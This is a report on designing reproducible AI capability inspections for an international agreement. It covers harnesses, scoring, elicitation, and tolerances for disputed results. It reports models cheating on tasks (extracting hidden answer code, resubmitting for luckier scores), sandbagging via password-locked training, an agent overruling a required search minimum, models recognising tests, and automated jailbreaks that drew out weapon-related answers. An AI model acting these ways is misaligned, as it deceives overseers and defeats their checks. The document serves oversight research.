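Even the human marks were hard to interpret. The Canadian team found that, when the user's request was harmless, both models seemed more resistant to planted instructions in Farsi than in English. The team attributed this to incompetence, because the models often failed to operate the tools they needed to carry out the attack in Farsi. A model might therefore become less safe as its Farsi improved. An inspectorate would want its protocol to count refusals separately from failed attempts.

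The national teams also reported different pass rates for Model A in English, 57.1 per cent in the Canadian analysis and 60 per cent in the French one. Seah and colleagues do not explain the gap, but it could come from how the teams treated unmarkable runs. A model that passes 89 of 156 tasks scores 57.1 per cent, but leaving out eight tasks that nobody could mark raises its score to 60.1 per cent. In an inspection, a gap of that size could move a model across a threshold.

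Britain led the cybersecurity strand and ran the tests with the EU's AI Office and Australia. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse them. Two open models, E and F, attempted 40 tasks from the Cybench benchmark and 79 from the Intercode benchmark. In each task, the model has to get past some form of computer security to find a hidden string of text. The baseline was ten attempts per task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) and a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how random the model's choice of the next token is. The institutes then changed one setting at a time.

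| Setting changed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | The largest effect: in one comparison, Model E succeeded in 67.5 per cent of attempts on Intercode and 10.5 per cent on Cybench |
| Temperature, from 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E's average score on Intercode fell by 39 per cent, while Model F's changed little |
| Token limit, from 2.5 to 5 million | Almost no additional successes |
| Number of attempts | Uncertainty shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off |
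| Instructions to the model | No significant effect |
| Loss of one tool | No significant effect on success, but far more tokens used |

The temperature result shows how easily a protocol can omit a relevant setting. Model F could choose only among the 64 likeliest tokens at each step, while Model E had no such limit, which may be why randomness reduced Model E's accuracy more. A protocol that fixed only the temperature would have left this difference in place. South Korea found no significant effect of temperature on Model A's safety scores, so an inspectorate also cannot assume that an effect found in one model will appear in another. Seah and colleagues' list of key findings mistakenly names Model F as the model whose accuracy fell, whereas their statistical analysis found the fall in Model E.

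Chance also affected which tasks a model solved. Over ten attempts at each of the 79 Intercode tasks, Model F solved 45 tasks only some of the time, and Model E did so for 39. Two laboratories that gave each model one attempt per task would therefore have got different lists of solved tasks, even with identical settings.

The finding on token limits no longer holds. The UK AI Security Institute and Irregular, the testing contractor, found that cybersecurity models since November 2025 can benefit from token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allow, and solve tasks that no model had solved before. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* adds that the measured speed of AI progress depends partly on the budget the tester picks. A budget copied from the 2025 exercise would now make a strong model look weak.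 A protocol would be safer if it required results at several budgets, so readers can see whether the score is still rising at the largest.

### Checking the tasks before using them

Technical problems in the test setup caused some of the failures in the cybersecurity strand. Both models failed Intercode's task 7 in all ten attempts. In the transcript that the researchers examined, the model could not download a file from the internet, although the file opened in an ordinary browser. The instructions for task 79 called a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four failures in ten attempts. A keyword search found signs of such problems in 40 per cent of Model F's failed attempts and 13 per cent of Model E's. Seah and colleagues think that the affected tasks could still be solved in other ways, but that the scores may be too low.

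OpenAI found a similar problem in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that developers had long used to compare their models. Automatic tests decide whether the model's code is correct. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. In at least 59.4 per cent of them, the tests rejected correct solutions, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) and The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, so a programmer who made no mistakes could have lost up to 16 percentage points. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores. Nobody could therefore tell whether a given score was too high or too low, and OpenAI declared that the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability.

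For an inspectorate, tests that reject correct answers are the more dangerous fault, because they can clear a model that has the skill. It could audit each task before adopting it:

- Have an expert solve the task in the sealed test environment, using only the tools that the target model will have.
- Have a second expert solve it by a different method, and confirm that the scorer accepts both answers and rejects a deliberately wrong one.
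- Settle ambiguous cases in advance. Markers in the 2025 exercise could not agree whether it is acceptable to send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.
- After the test, read the transcripts of any task that every model failed.

The last check will sometimes reveal a broken task that the inspectorate has to drop. The protocol should list the grounds for dropping a task. Otherwise, an inspected state will find fault with exactly the tasks its model completed.

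### What the protocol has to fix

The experience of the joint exercise and the options in Petri and Inspect suggest the following contents.

| Item | What to fix and record |
|---|---|
| Target model | Hash of the weights, and which safeguards are on |
| Harness | Instructions, memory, software versions and the systems the model can reach |
| Tools | Every tool, and the longest output it can return before the software cuts it off |
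| Budget | Tokens, turns and hours for each attempt |
| Attempts | Number per task, and how to combine them into one score |
| Sampling | Temperature and every other setting that limits the choice of tokens |
| Testing agent | Evaluator model, opening instruction and number of searches |
| Judge | Model version, instructions, scale, and treatment of refusals and unmarkable runs |
| Logs | Every message, tool call, error and score, including failed runs and abandoned branches |

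Official testers already record much of this. The report on OpenAI's o1 model by US AISI (2024), the predecessor of CAISI, has separate sections on the agent's design, the number of attempts and their cost, the uncertainty of the results, the sampling settings and the review of transcripts.

The rule for combining attempts needs particular care because it can change the result. According to Meridian Labs' *Running Audits*, Petri's users can choose the average or the maximum, among other options. If five runs of a scenario score 2, 2, 2, 2 and 9 for dangerous behaviour, the average is 3.4 and the maximum is 9. A common measure for tests of ability is pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 10 per cent chance of solving a task in one attempt has a 65 per cent chance of solving it at least once in ten. An agreement about dangerous abilities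 should probably require pass@k, because an attacker can try again, but it should also require the average.

*Running Audits* also reports that Meridian Labs trusts differences between Petri runs more than absolute scores, because judges are fairly consistent within one marking scheme but not perfectly calibrated. An agreement with a rule such as "no declared model may score above 6" would therefore rely on the less trustworthy number. It would be sounder to test a reference model under the same scheme and set the limit relative to its score. If the marking scheme changed, both models would need to be tested again.

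Complete logs are needed because a score doesn't show how the model achieved it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that two models with similar pass rates can differ in how often they take disruptive actions or misreport their progress.

### Replaying a test and repeating the search

Even when a protocol specifies everything in the table, two runs of the test can differ, because the testing agent writes its messages in response to what the target does. A second party that doubts a finding therefore has to decide what it wants to check.

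The easiest check is to have other judges, human or AI, mark the recorded transcript. This needs no access to the target model, but it only tests whether other judges would mark the transcript the same way.

Replaying the log goes further, since the second party sends the agent's recorded messages to the target again. But the target may answer differently. In the Nevada conversation, it might ask how much money the user has, and the next recorded message would then make no sense. Petri raises an error when a replay departs from the recorded steps. It can also store the models' replies and reuse them so that the replay matches the record, but the second party is then checking the software and the record and learns nothing new about the model.

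Repeating the search means giving a fresh testing agent the same question and letting it choose its own approach. The strongest confirmation is for the new agent to reach the same conclusion by a different route. A search that finds nothing proves little. If an agent finds a certain weakness in one search out of five, a second party that searches three times will miss it 51 per cent of the time, and an inspected state could present this as a refutation.

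The inspectorate could reduce this problem by separating discovery from confirmation. The agent searches freely, and when it finds something, the inspectorate turns the scenario into a test with fixed messages, tools and scoring. Both parties then run that test many times. If the behaviour appears in 30 per cent of runs, the chance of missing it in 20 runs is less than one in a thousand. Meridian Labs divides its own tools in a similar way, recommending Petri for exploratory testing and a companion tool, Bloom, described in its *Petri Bloom*, for reproducible comparisons between models. Bloom generates a set of scenarios and a marking scale from a description of the behaviour, and testers can reuse both. However, an AI agent still conducts each conversation, so the dialogue varies between runs even when the starting point is the same.

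Not every discovery can become a fixed test with automatic scoring. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* describes sabotage tests in which the agent builds the environment as the test runs, so the researchers could not specify in advance which action would count as sabotage. They relied on the target's written reasoning and still had to read transcripts by hand. AI agents first selected the transcripts worth reading, and the researchers acknowledge that this step may have discarded some real cases of sabotage.

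When a search finds nothing, the protocol should require the inspectorate to report how many searches it ran and how many turns each one had, so that another party can try a more thorough search. For example, the inspectorate should report "no violation in 200 searches of 235 turns" rather than just "no violation found". The number of turns matters because a longer search can try more approaches. *Improving audit realism with inference time compute* raised the limit from Petri's usual 30 turns to 235, which produced transcripts with a median of eight or nine branches, each a separate line of attack on the same target.

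All of these checks depend on the logs, and the inspected state will not want complete logs of its best model to leave the country. The logs could stay in the sealed room where the test took place, with each side holding a hash of them. A member state that disputed a finding would then send its experts there to check the logs against the hash and replay the test.

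## Drawing out a model's full capability: testing agents and human experts compared

A low score alone cannot clear a model, because it can have causes other than a lack of skill. If an agreement forbids models with a certain dangerous skill, the other member states will want reason to believe that nobody could get the model to use that skill, including people with more time and better tools than the inspectors had. No test directly measures the most a model can do, so testers have to keep trying to raise the score and cite their effort as evidence of where the limit lies.

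In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind proposes that the effort to draw out a model's capabilities should match what a motivated bad actor would put into prompting, fine-tuning and extra computing. Its researchers admit that further improvement is always possible, so there is no clear point at which to stop. Developers do not always show that they have done enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer half marks because its framework listed elicitation methods but offered no evidence that they would match a real attacker's.

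### How much a weak test can hide

The harness alone can change the result a great deal. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026) set Claude Opus 4.8 to attack a practice network deliberately built with many weaknesses. The model produced 18 confirmed findings at $8.26 each with direct prompting, and 31 at $3.63 each in a purpose-built harness. The older Opus 4.6 produced 27 in the same harness, so a tester who gave the harness only to the older model would have judged it the more dangerous of the two.

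Server outages can cause a low score, as can faulty tasks like those in the 2025 joint exercise. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) describes 400 attacks by several models on one unchanging target. Some of the Claude runs ended early because the provider's servers were overloaded. In their first draft, the researchers confused these outages with the models' own refusals and failures, and they had to reclassify the runs. An inspectorate that made the same mistake could clear a model whose low score was caused by an overloaded server.

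Outsiders may also build better harnesses than official testers do. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, argue that some earlier evaluations had badly underestimated AI systems. They opened two hacking competitions to teams running AI agents and offered $7,500 in prizes in total. The AI teams reached the top 5 per cent of 400 teams in one competition and the top 10 per cent of 8,000 in the other. An inspectorate could not give the public a declared model, but it could offer prizes for the best harness on an open-weight model and then use the winning harness in the sealed room.

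### What repeated attempts buy

The clearest advantage of testing agents is volume. If a behaviour appears with probability p in one attempt, the probability that it appears at least once in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

The term 1 − p is the chance that one attempt shows nothing. Raising it to the power k gives the chance that every attempt shows nothing, and subtracting that from 1 gives the chance of at least one appearance.

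| Attempts | Behaviour with a 1 in 100 chance | Behaviour with a 1 in 1,000 chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

A human expert who needed ten minutes per attempt would take 50 hours to make 300 attempts. Thirty copies of an agent working at the same pace would take 100 minutes.

The same arithmetic gives a limited upper bound. If a behaviour never appears in 300 attempts, the inspectorate can say with 95 per cent confidence that its rate is below about 1 per cent. As a rule of thumb, the bound is three divided by the number of attempts, so ruling out a one-in-a-million behaviour would take about three million attempts.

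Any such rate depends on which prompts the model receives, so *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates the chance of rare behaviour for a stated distribution of prompts. Its estimates for ten open-weight models agreed closely with plain repeated sampling where the researchers compared the two, but they did not validate estimates for much rarer behaviours. An inspectorate would have to publish its prompt distribution along with its bound, because an attacker can choose prompts that the distribution hardly covers.

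The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, and it is most likely to mislead when they are not. Suppose a testing agent has a one in ten chance of picking the right approach, and a skill appears in 10 per cent of attempts with that approach and in none with any other. The average is still 1 per cent per attempt, so the formula gives a 95 per cent chance of seeing the skill at least once in 300 attempts. But if a single agent keeps to one approach for all 300, the chance is only 10 per cent. If thirty agents choose separately and make ten attempts each, it is 87 per cent.

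Real agents do get stuck in this way. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic's investigator agent had to find a goal that researchers had hidden in a model. It tended to fixate on early hypotheses and succeeded in 13 per cent of single runs. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the figure to 42 per cent. Four fully independent runs would have done as well if somebody could recognise the right answer among their results, so either the agents repeated one another's mistakes or the pooling step discarded some correct answers.

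The inspectorate should therefore vary the evaluator model and the opening instructions, and report the number of distinct approaches alongside its search counts.

### Agents and professionals on a live network

The most detailed comparison comes from computer security. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, had ten professionals and several AI agents look for weaknesses in a university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. The professionals received $2,000 each and agreed to work for at least ten hours. The researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, ran for 16 hours, but they counted only the first ten. Serious and technically difficult findings added more to the total score.

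| Tester | Findings | Share that were valid | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with a mix of models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

ARTEMIS with a mix of models beat nine of the ten professionals. The three rows for GPT-5 again show the effect of the harness, since it scored almost three times as high in ARTEMIS as in CyAgent. Two other agents refused the task outright, although ARTEMIS ran on the same models without refusals.

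The cost advantage of agents over human experts is smaller than it first seems. ARTEMIS with GPT-5 cost $18 an hour, but almost half of its findings were false. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, about what Lin and colleagues estimate for a professional penetration tester. The hourly figures also leave out the work of checking the false findings.

Each side found vulnerabilities the other missed. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take control of Windows machines through a graphical web page. ARTEMIS, which works through text commands, reported minor faults in the same software and moved on. But it broke into an old server that the professionals had given up on because their browsers refused to load its page. It also probed several targets at once, while one professional noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it.

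Lin and colleagues then gave ARTEMIS hints about four weaknesses it had missed. With hints of varying detail, it found each one at least once, so it had the skill to exploit them but had not looked in the right places. An inspectorate could use hints in the same way to learn why a target model failed. It would have to record how much each hint gave away, because with a detailed enough hint, the human supplies the ability the test is meant to measure.

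The sample was too small for meaningful statistical tests, and the university's staff knew about the exercise and approved actions they would normally have blocked. The models are from 2025 and well behind today's, so the study probably understates what agents can do now. More importantly for an inspectorate, the agents were testing a network rather than another AI model, so the results are good evidence about searching a large system for faults but weaker evidence about drawing a hidden skill out of a model.

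### Getting past a model's safeguards

Some comparisons do have an AI model as the target. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) analysed attempts at AI-security challenges on a platform called Crucible. People who worked entirely by hand succeeded in 47.6 per cent of cases, and people who used any automation succeeded in 69.5 per cent. Purely automated approaches succeeded in 76.9 per cent of cases, and mixtures of automated and manual work in 63.1 per cent.

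This does not show that human involvement makes automation worse. Only 3 to 5 per cent of users automated anything, and they may have been the more skilled ones. Users may also have turned to manual work when their software was already failing, which would lower the figure for mixed manual and automated work. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) gives two more reasons to treat such figures with caution: human competitors range from experts to beginners, and software often makes orders of magnitude more attempts than they do.

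At the British institute, automated prompting has drawn out an answer that direct questions did not. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes staff asking an unnamed model, in various ways, for help with a biological weapon. The model refused. The staff then used their own software to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually gave a detailed answer. The result depended on human specialists as well as automation, because the specialists had written the software and knew what a dangerous answer would look like.

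Human testers still get past safeguards, but more slowly. According to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*, the institute's testers once needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak (a general way round a model's safety rules), but needed several hours for the next generation of models. If that trend continues, a human team on a short inspection may run out of time, and its failure would reflect the length of the visit more than the model itself.

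Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, asked 71 auditors to look for failures in AI shopping assistants, with and without help from agents. One agent suggested attacks, another flagged possible failures and a third drafted the report. With the agents' help, the average success rate of attacks rose from 4.0 to 14.2 per cent, and individual auditors tried a wider range of attacks. However, the suggestions could also narrow what an auditor tried next. Although auditors had the final say on what counted as a failure, they often accepted the agents' verdicts and drafts with few changes. Shopping assistants are very different from weapons, but an inspector facing hundreds of flagged transcripts would have the same temptation to agree.

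### Dangerous knowledge

Biology and chemistry seem to have no equivalent of the ARTEMIS study, in which experts and agents tested the same target under the same conditions. The evidence in those fields is about how to divide the work between experts and agents.

Human experts are an obvious choice for marking a model's answers, but the task is getting harder for them. The UK AI Security Institute reports that models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in both subjects and at solving problems in laboratory work. An expert may therefore be unable to tell whether an unfamiliar answer is wrong or better than their own.

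Expert judgement may be more useful before the test than after it. For *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), 14 experts wrote 107 tasks, some with a hazard hidden in the attached data. In one version of the test, the model accepts or refuses each task and chooses its reasons from a fixed list. Software compares the choice with the reasons a human reviewer assigned. Because the experts' judgement is already in the answer key, the software can use the same key to mark any number of models. This test measures whether a model notices a danger. An inspectorate would need other tasks to measure what the model could do for somebody with bad intentions.

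*ABC-Bench* (2026) ranks fully automatic marking as the best way to mark biological tests, because it lets testers run many models and vary the settings. A validated judge model comes second. Experts should mark by hand only when neither will work, using a marking scheme that leaves little room for opinion.

### Research with and without a score to improve

Two studies from 2026 test agents on AI research and reach nearly opposite results. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to devise training that would reduce a known fault in a small model, such as a tendency to deceive. Five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and saw a score after each attempt. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method.

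The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven faults that the humans worked on, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so. Five agents at about $4 an hour each would cost about $128 over that time, plus the cost of the chips for training. Each human participant cost $150 an hour, or $1,200 for the full eight hours.

Chen and colleagues say that this is not a direct comparison. Unlike the agents, the humans could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, which makes it look better than it is. Chen and colleagues take the study as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents produce many promising methods, and people refine them.

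Part of elicitation has the same form as repairing a model, though testing and repair are different tasks. An inspectorate that wants to raise a target model's score on a fixed set of tasks could let agents try hundreds of prompts, tools and training recipes. The agents in the study, however, converged on the same ideas, and 98 per cent of their methods against sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) relied on one basic technique. They also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. Trying again is legitimate in elicitation, but only if the record counts every attempt.

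Agents did much worse without a score to guide them. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, computing for experiments and $3,000 of model use. The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments. One author from each original paper then reviewed the agent's version and rejected it, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

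The agents gave up too early. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent. Other AI systems reviewed the work and pointed out many of the flaws that the human reviewers later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. One human reviewer objected that the agent had claimed no usable signal existed after trying a few without success.

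An inspectorate would make the same mistake if it cleared a model after a few failed attacks. The study covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew they were reading an AI system's work, but a further run with a different model and harness produced similar failures. Most inspections would be less demanding for an agent than writing an original research paper, so the study bears mainly on the open-ended part of testing, where the tester has to decide what would settle the question and when to start again. Requiring a minimum amount of searching may help if the agents cannot waive it. Kirgis and colleagues required 48 hours of exploration before writing could begin, but a second agent was able to overrule the requirement.

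### When a model or its developer holds back

All the comparisons so far assume that the target model is performing as well as it can. Sandbagging breaks that assumption. It is hard to prove because, as *Propensities Please* (2026) points out, it is underperformance relative to a capability the tester may not know.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, used a contest between two teams from the British institute and its research partners to test how well sandbagging can be detected. The red team prepared five models and trained two of them to do badly on certain tasks unless a password appeared in the prompt. The other three were honest. The red team also gave models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the blue team, whose three or four members had to identify the sandbagging models.

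After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, varying prompts and examining the models' internal activity, the blue team had classified one of the five models correctly. It had missed one sandbagger and wrongly classified all three honest models as sandbaggers. With 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models, it got two right, compared with an average of two and a half from tossing a coin for each model.

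Training was much better at removing sandbagging than at identifying it. Training on a single correct demonstration restored both sandbaggers to full performance. But the same training also improved some honest models, so a jump in the score did not prove deceit. An agreement could avoid much of this difficulty by applying its limits to the score after training. The inspectorate would then report what it got the model to do, without having to prove why the first score was low.

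A determined state could exploit gaps in the method. Training worked only when the demonstration came from the same kind of task. In the contest, a stronger model wrote the demonstrations, but there may be nobody to write them when the target is the most capable model in the world and no expert has the skill being tested. Taylor and colleagues also warn that models with a password may be easier to restore than models that hold back for reasons of their own.

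Other countermeasures have less evidence behind them:

- Probes are small programs that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. They gave the blue team some correct signals, but the double negatives set off false alarms. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites newer work in which probes varied from model to model and generalised poorly across kinds of deception.
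- *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) proposes adjusting a few parts of the model's internal activity as it works, which leaves the weights unchanged. The same technique can detect sandbagging on new sets of questions, but not sandbagging that works by a different mechanism. The inspected state would choose the mechanism.
- Reinforcement learning rewards the model for successful attempts, so it does not need a demonstration. If a skill fails to appear even after such training, the case for the model's safety is stronger. However, *Exploration Hacking* (2026) warns that a model that recognises the purpose of the training might avoid ever succeeding, which would leave nothing to reward.

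An inspection could itself give a model a reason to sandbag, or deliberately underperform. *Propensities Please* trained the model Kimi K2.6 on invented documents and then told it that high scorers would lose some of their abilities. The paper concluded that a model might sandbag when it believes that oversight is effective. The set-up was artificial and does not show that models sandbag unprompted.

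A company sells its model's abilities, so it usually wants high scores. It may prefer a low score on a dangerous skill, because a high one brings expensive safeguards. But customers and former employees may notice if the model can do more than the company admitted. A state that builds a model for its armed forces or intelligence services has no customers to impress. If the agreement limits capability, a low score lets the state keep the model, and secrecy laws can keep its staff quiet. The state could use the red team's method, training the model to hide its abilities unless given a password, and not tell the inspectors.

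Scher and Thiergart observed in 2024 that outside evaluations relied almost entirely on trusting developers not to work against the testers. They suggest that countries also use their intelligence services to look for signs that a state is using a far more capable model than the one it submitted. Such signs might appear in the state's economy or armed forces, but they expect two important uses, cyber operations and further AI development, to be hard to detect from outside.

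### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it has worked out that it is being tested. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), Anthropic reported that in roughly 9 per cent of transcripts from one behavioural evaluation, Claude Opus 4.7 said it was being tested. In another case, a model guessed that it was taking the BrowseComp benchmark and used the reasoning skill that the benchmark measures to get round it.

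These are only the cases in which the model stated its suspicion. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) covers cases in which a model recognizes a test without saying so, which a person reading its reasoning would miss. The studies it reviews differ on how much this recognition matters. In one study, adding or removing thoughts about being in a test changed how often models acted covertly. In another, on open-weight models, such changes had at most small effects on the answers.

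Even measuring how well models recognise tests is difficult. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that frontier models can often tell a test from real use. But the ranking of models could change depending on which model wrote the examples of real use, and a way of asking that worked well for one model could do little better than chance for another. A single percentage for "test awareness" is therefore a poor basis for comparing two countries' models.

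A hacking exercise still soundly measures a model's ability if the model recognises the test but does its best. Recognition does more damage to tests of behaviour, where a model may act safely because it suspects that somebody is watching. Li and colleagues' tool works with any test written for Inspect, the British institute's framework, so an inspectorate could use it to check how recognisable its own tests are and replace the most obvious ones. Where the inspectorate cannot make a test realistic enough, it can report only safe behaviour in conditions that the model could recognise as a test, as *The Evaluation Differential* recommends.

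### Dividing the work

The evidence favours agents for searching and repetition, and people for choosing the question and judging whether the search was good enough.

| Task | Who should do it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which skills to test and what would count as evidence | People | Agents judged this badly in open-ended research |
| Writing the first test cases in a specialist subject | People | Agents need good examples to start from |
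| Repeating attempts and varying prompts | Agents | Rare behaviours may need hundreds or thousands of attempts |
| Improving the harness or the training against a fixed score | Agents, with a human check on the record | Agents search quickly but converge on similar ideas and sometimes cheat |
| Finding out why the target failed | Both | A human hint can show whether the skill is missing or only the direction |
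| Confirming a reported success | Software where possible, otherwise people | Agents report more false findings than professionals do |
| Deciding that the search has gone far enough | People | Agents stop early and overstate negative results |

The second row has support from a testing practitioner, who said in *Organization Matters* (2025) that many human experts must supply the first problems and principles for automated tools, because the tools have nothing to build on in a new subject. Chen and colleagues found that human starting ideas did not help their agents, but those agents had published research to read and a score to guide them. An inspectorate testing for a new kind of danger may have neither.

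In practice, agents and people would take turns. Agents would first run a broad search. People would then read a sample of the failures, remove those with technical causes and suggest approaches that no agent had tried. The agents would try each suggestion many times, and the inspectorate would train the target model on a demonstration and test it again.

The inspectorate should know how often its agents miss things before it relies on a search that finds nothing. Anthropic has released AuditBench, a set of 56 models in which researchers planted hidden behaviours. If a testing agent finds the behaviour in 40 of the 56, then its finding nothing in a new model is weak evidence that nothing is hidden there, and the other member states should see that figure alongside the result. Even a perfect score would show only that the agent can find the kinds of behaviour in the set.

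The parties would still have to agree when to stop testing. One possible rule is to continue until two successive rounds, run on different evaluator models and with new human suggestions, each raise the target's score by less than an agreed amount. This would prevent the inspectorate from stopping just because its agents had run out of ideas, and an inspected state from ending the search at the first low score. It would not prove that the model could not score higher.

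## Setting tolerances and retesting when results differ

Suppose the inspectorate reports that a model solved 50 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, and the inspected state's engineers report 42 per cent. The gap may be meaningless, or one side may have made a mistake or be lying. The parties need a tolerance, which is the largest difference they will treat as agreement, and a procedure for larger gaps. They should settle both before the first test, because once they have seen the scores, each side will know which tolerance suits it.

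| Cause of the gap | Usual sign | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Each party solves some tasks that the other does not | More attempts |
| Different harnesses | One party does better on most tasks, especially long ones | Each party runs the other's harness |
| Different scoring rules | The logs look alike but the marks differ | Marking the same logs under both rules |
| Faulty tasks | The differences cluster in a few tasks | Repairing those tasks and running them again |
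| A changed model | The hashes do not match | Returning to the deposited version |
| Bad faith | A party withholds logs or refuses a rerun | A third tester |

These signs are only a guide. Two causes can operate at once, and a dishonest party can imitate an innocent one.

### How far a harness can move a score

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules by playing. GPT-6 Astra has two scores on it, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that they come from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI features, designed for its own models, that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. The two tests also used different levels of reasoning effort,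 the setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At maximum effort, the harness alone accounts for 36 points. Effort made a large difference in one harness and almost none in the other, so two parties who fixed the effort but forgot about memory would still have disagreed. People can also easily leave out the harness when they quote a score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how the press, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the Standard harness.

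OpenAI had already disputed Sol's low score in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI's engineers kept the reasoning and summarised long conversations instead of cutting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

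Both sides had measured correctly. ARC Prize wanted to test every developer's model in the same plain harness, and OpenAI wanted to know what its model could do in the conditions it was trained for. ARC Prize now publishes and labels both kinds of result.

An inspectorate could also publish both scores, but the agreement has to specify which one the limit applies to. If the limit concerns what somebody could do with the model, it should apply to the highest score from any harness that follows the test's rules. The common harness would still be useful for comparing countries' models.

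Unlike OpenAI, a state whose model had scored low on a dangerous skill would not volunteer such settings. The agreement should therefore require each state to declare the harness it uses itself, and make it a breach to hide a better one.

### One set of runs, three results

Scoring rules can have an even larger effect. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes with 50% success. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in its usual harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended on how METR treated the attempts in which the model cheated.

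| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

If an agreement had set a limit of 50 hours, the usual rule would have cleared the model, counting cheating as success would have put it far over, and excluding the cheating attempts would have been inconclusive. More runs would narrow the intervals but not settle which rule is right.

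METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had supplied those scores, and an inspectorate could hardly resolve a dispute with figures from the party it was inspecting.

Leaving out the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of its long tasks, which are the most informative ones for a strong model. Counting the attempts as failures is a problem if the agreement limits hacking skill, because breaking into the scoring system may demonstrate that skill. An inspectorate would do better to close the loophole, rerun the affected tasks and report the cheating separately. METR notes that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so both parties would have to use the same wording in the rerun.

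### How large a gap chance can explain

In the opening example, suppose each party ran 200 tasks, drawn separately from the same pool. The state's engineers recorded 84 successes and the inspectorate 100. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much the gap would typically vary by chance, is:

√(0.42 × 0.58 ÷ 200 + 0.50 × 0.50 ÷ 200) = 0.0497

The standard error of the difference is about 5 percentage points. By convention, a difference is significant at the 5 per cent level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which here is 9.7 points. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in only about one in 20 comparisons. The gap of 8 points is smaller, so the parties have no good evidence that their tests differ. A tolerance of about 10 points would be reasonable for two tests of this size.

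However, a gap within the tolerance does not prove that the tests agree. If one set-up really did score 8 points higher than the other, two tests of 200 tasks would produce a significant difference only about 36 per cent of the time. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, each party would need this many tasks:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.42 × 0.58 + 0.50 × 0.50) ÷ 0.08² ≈ 605

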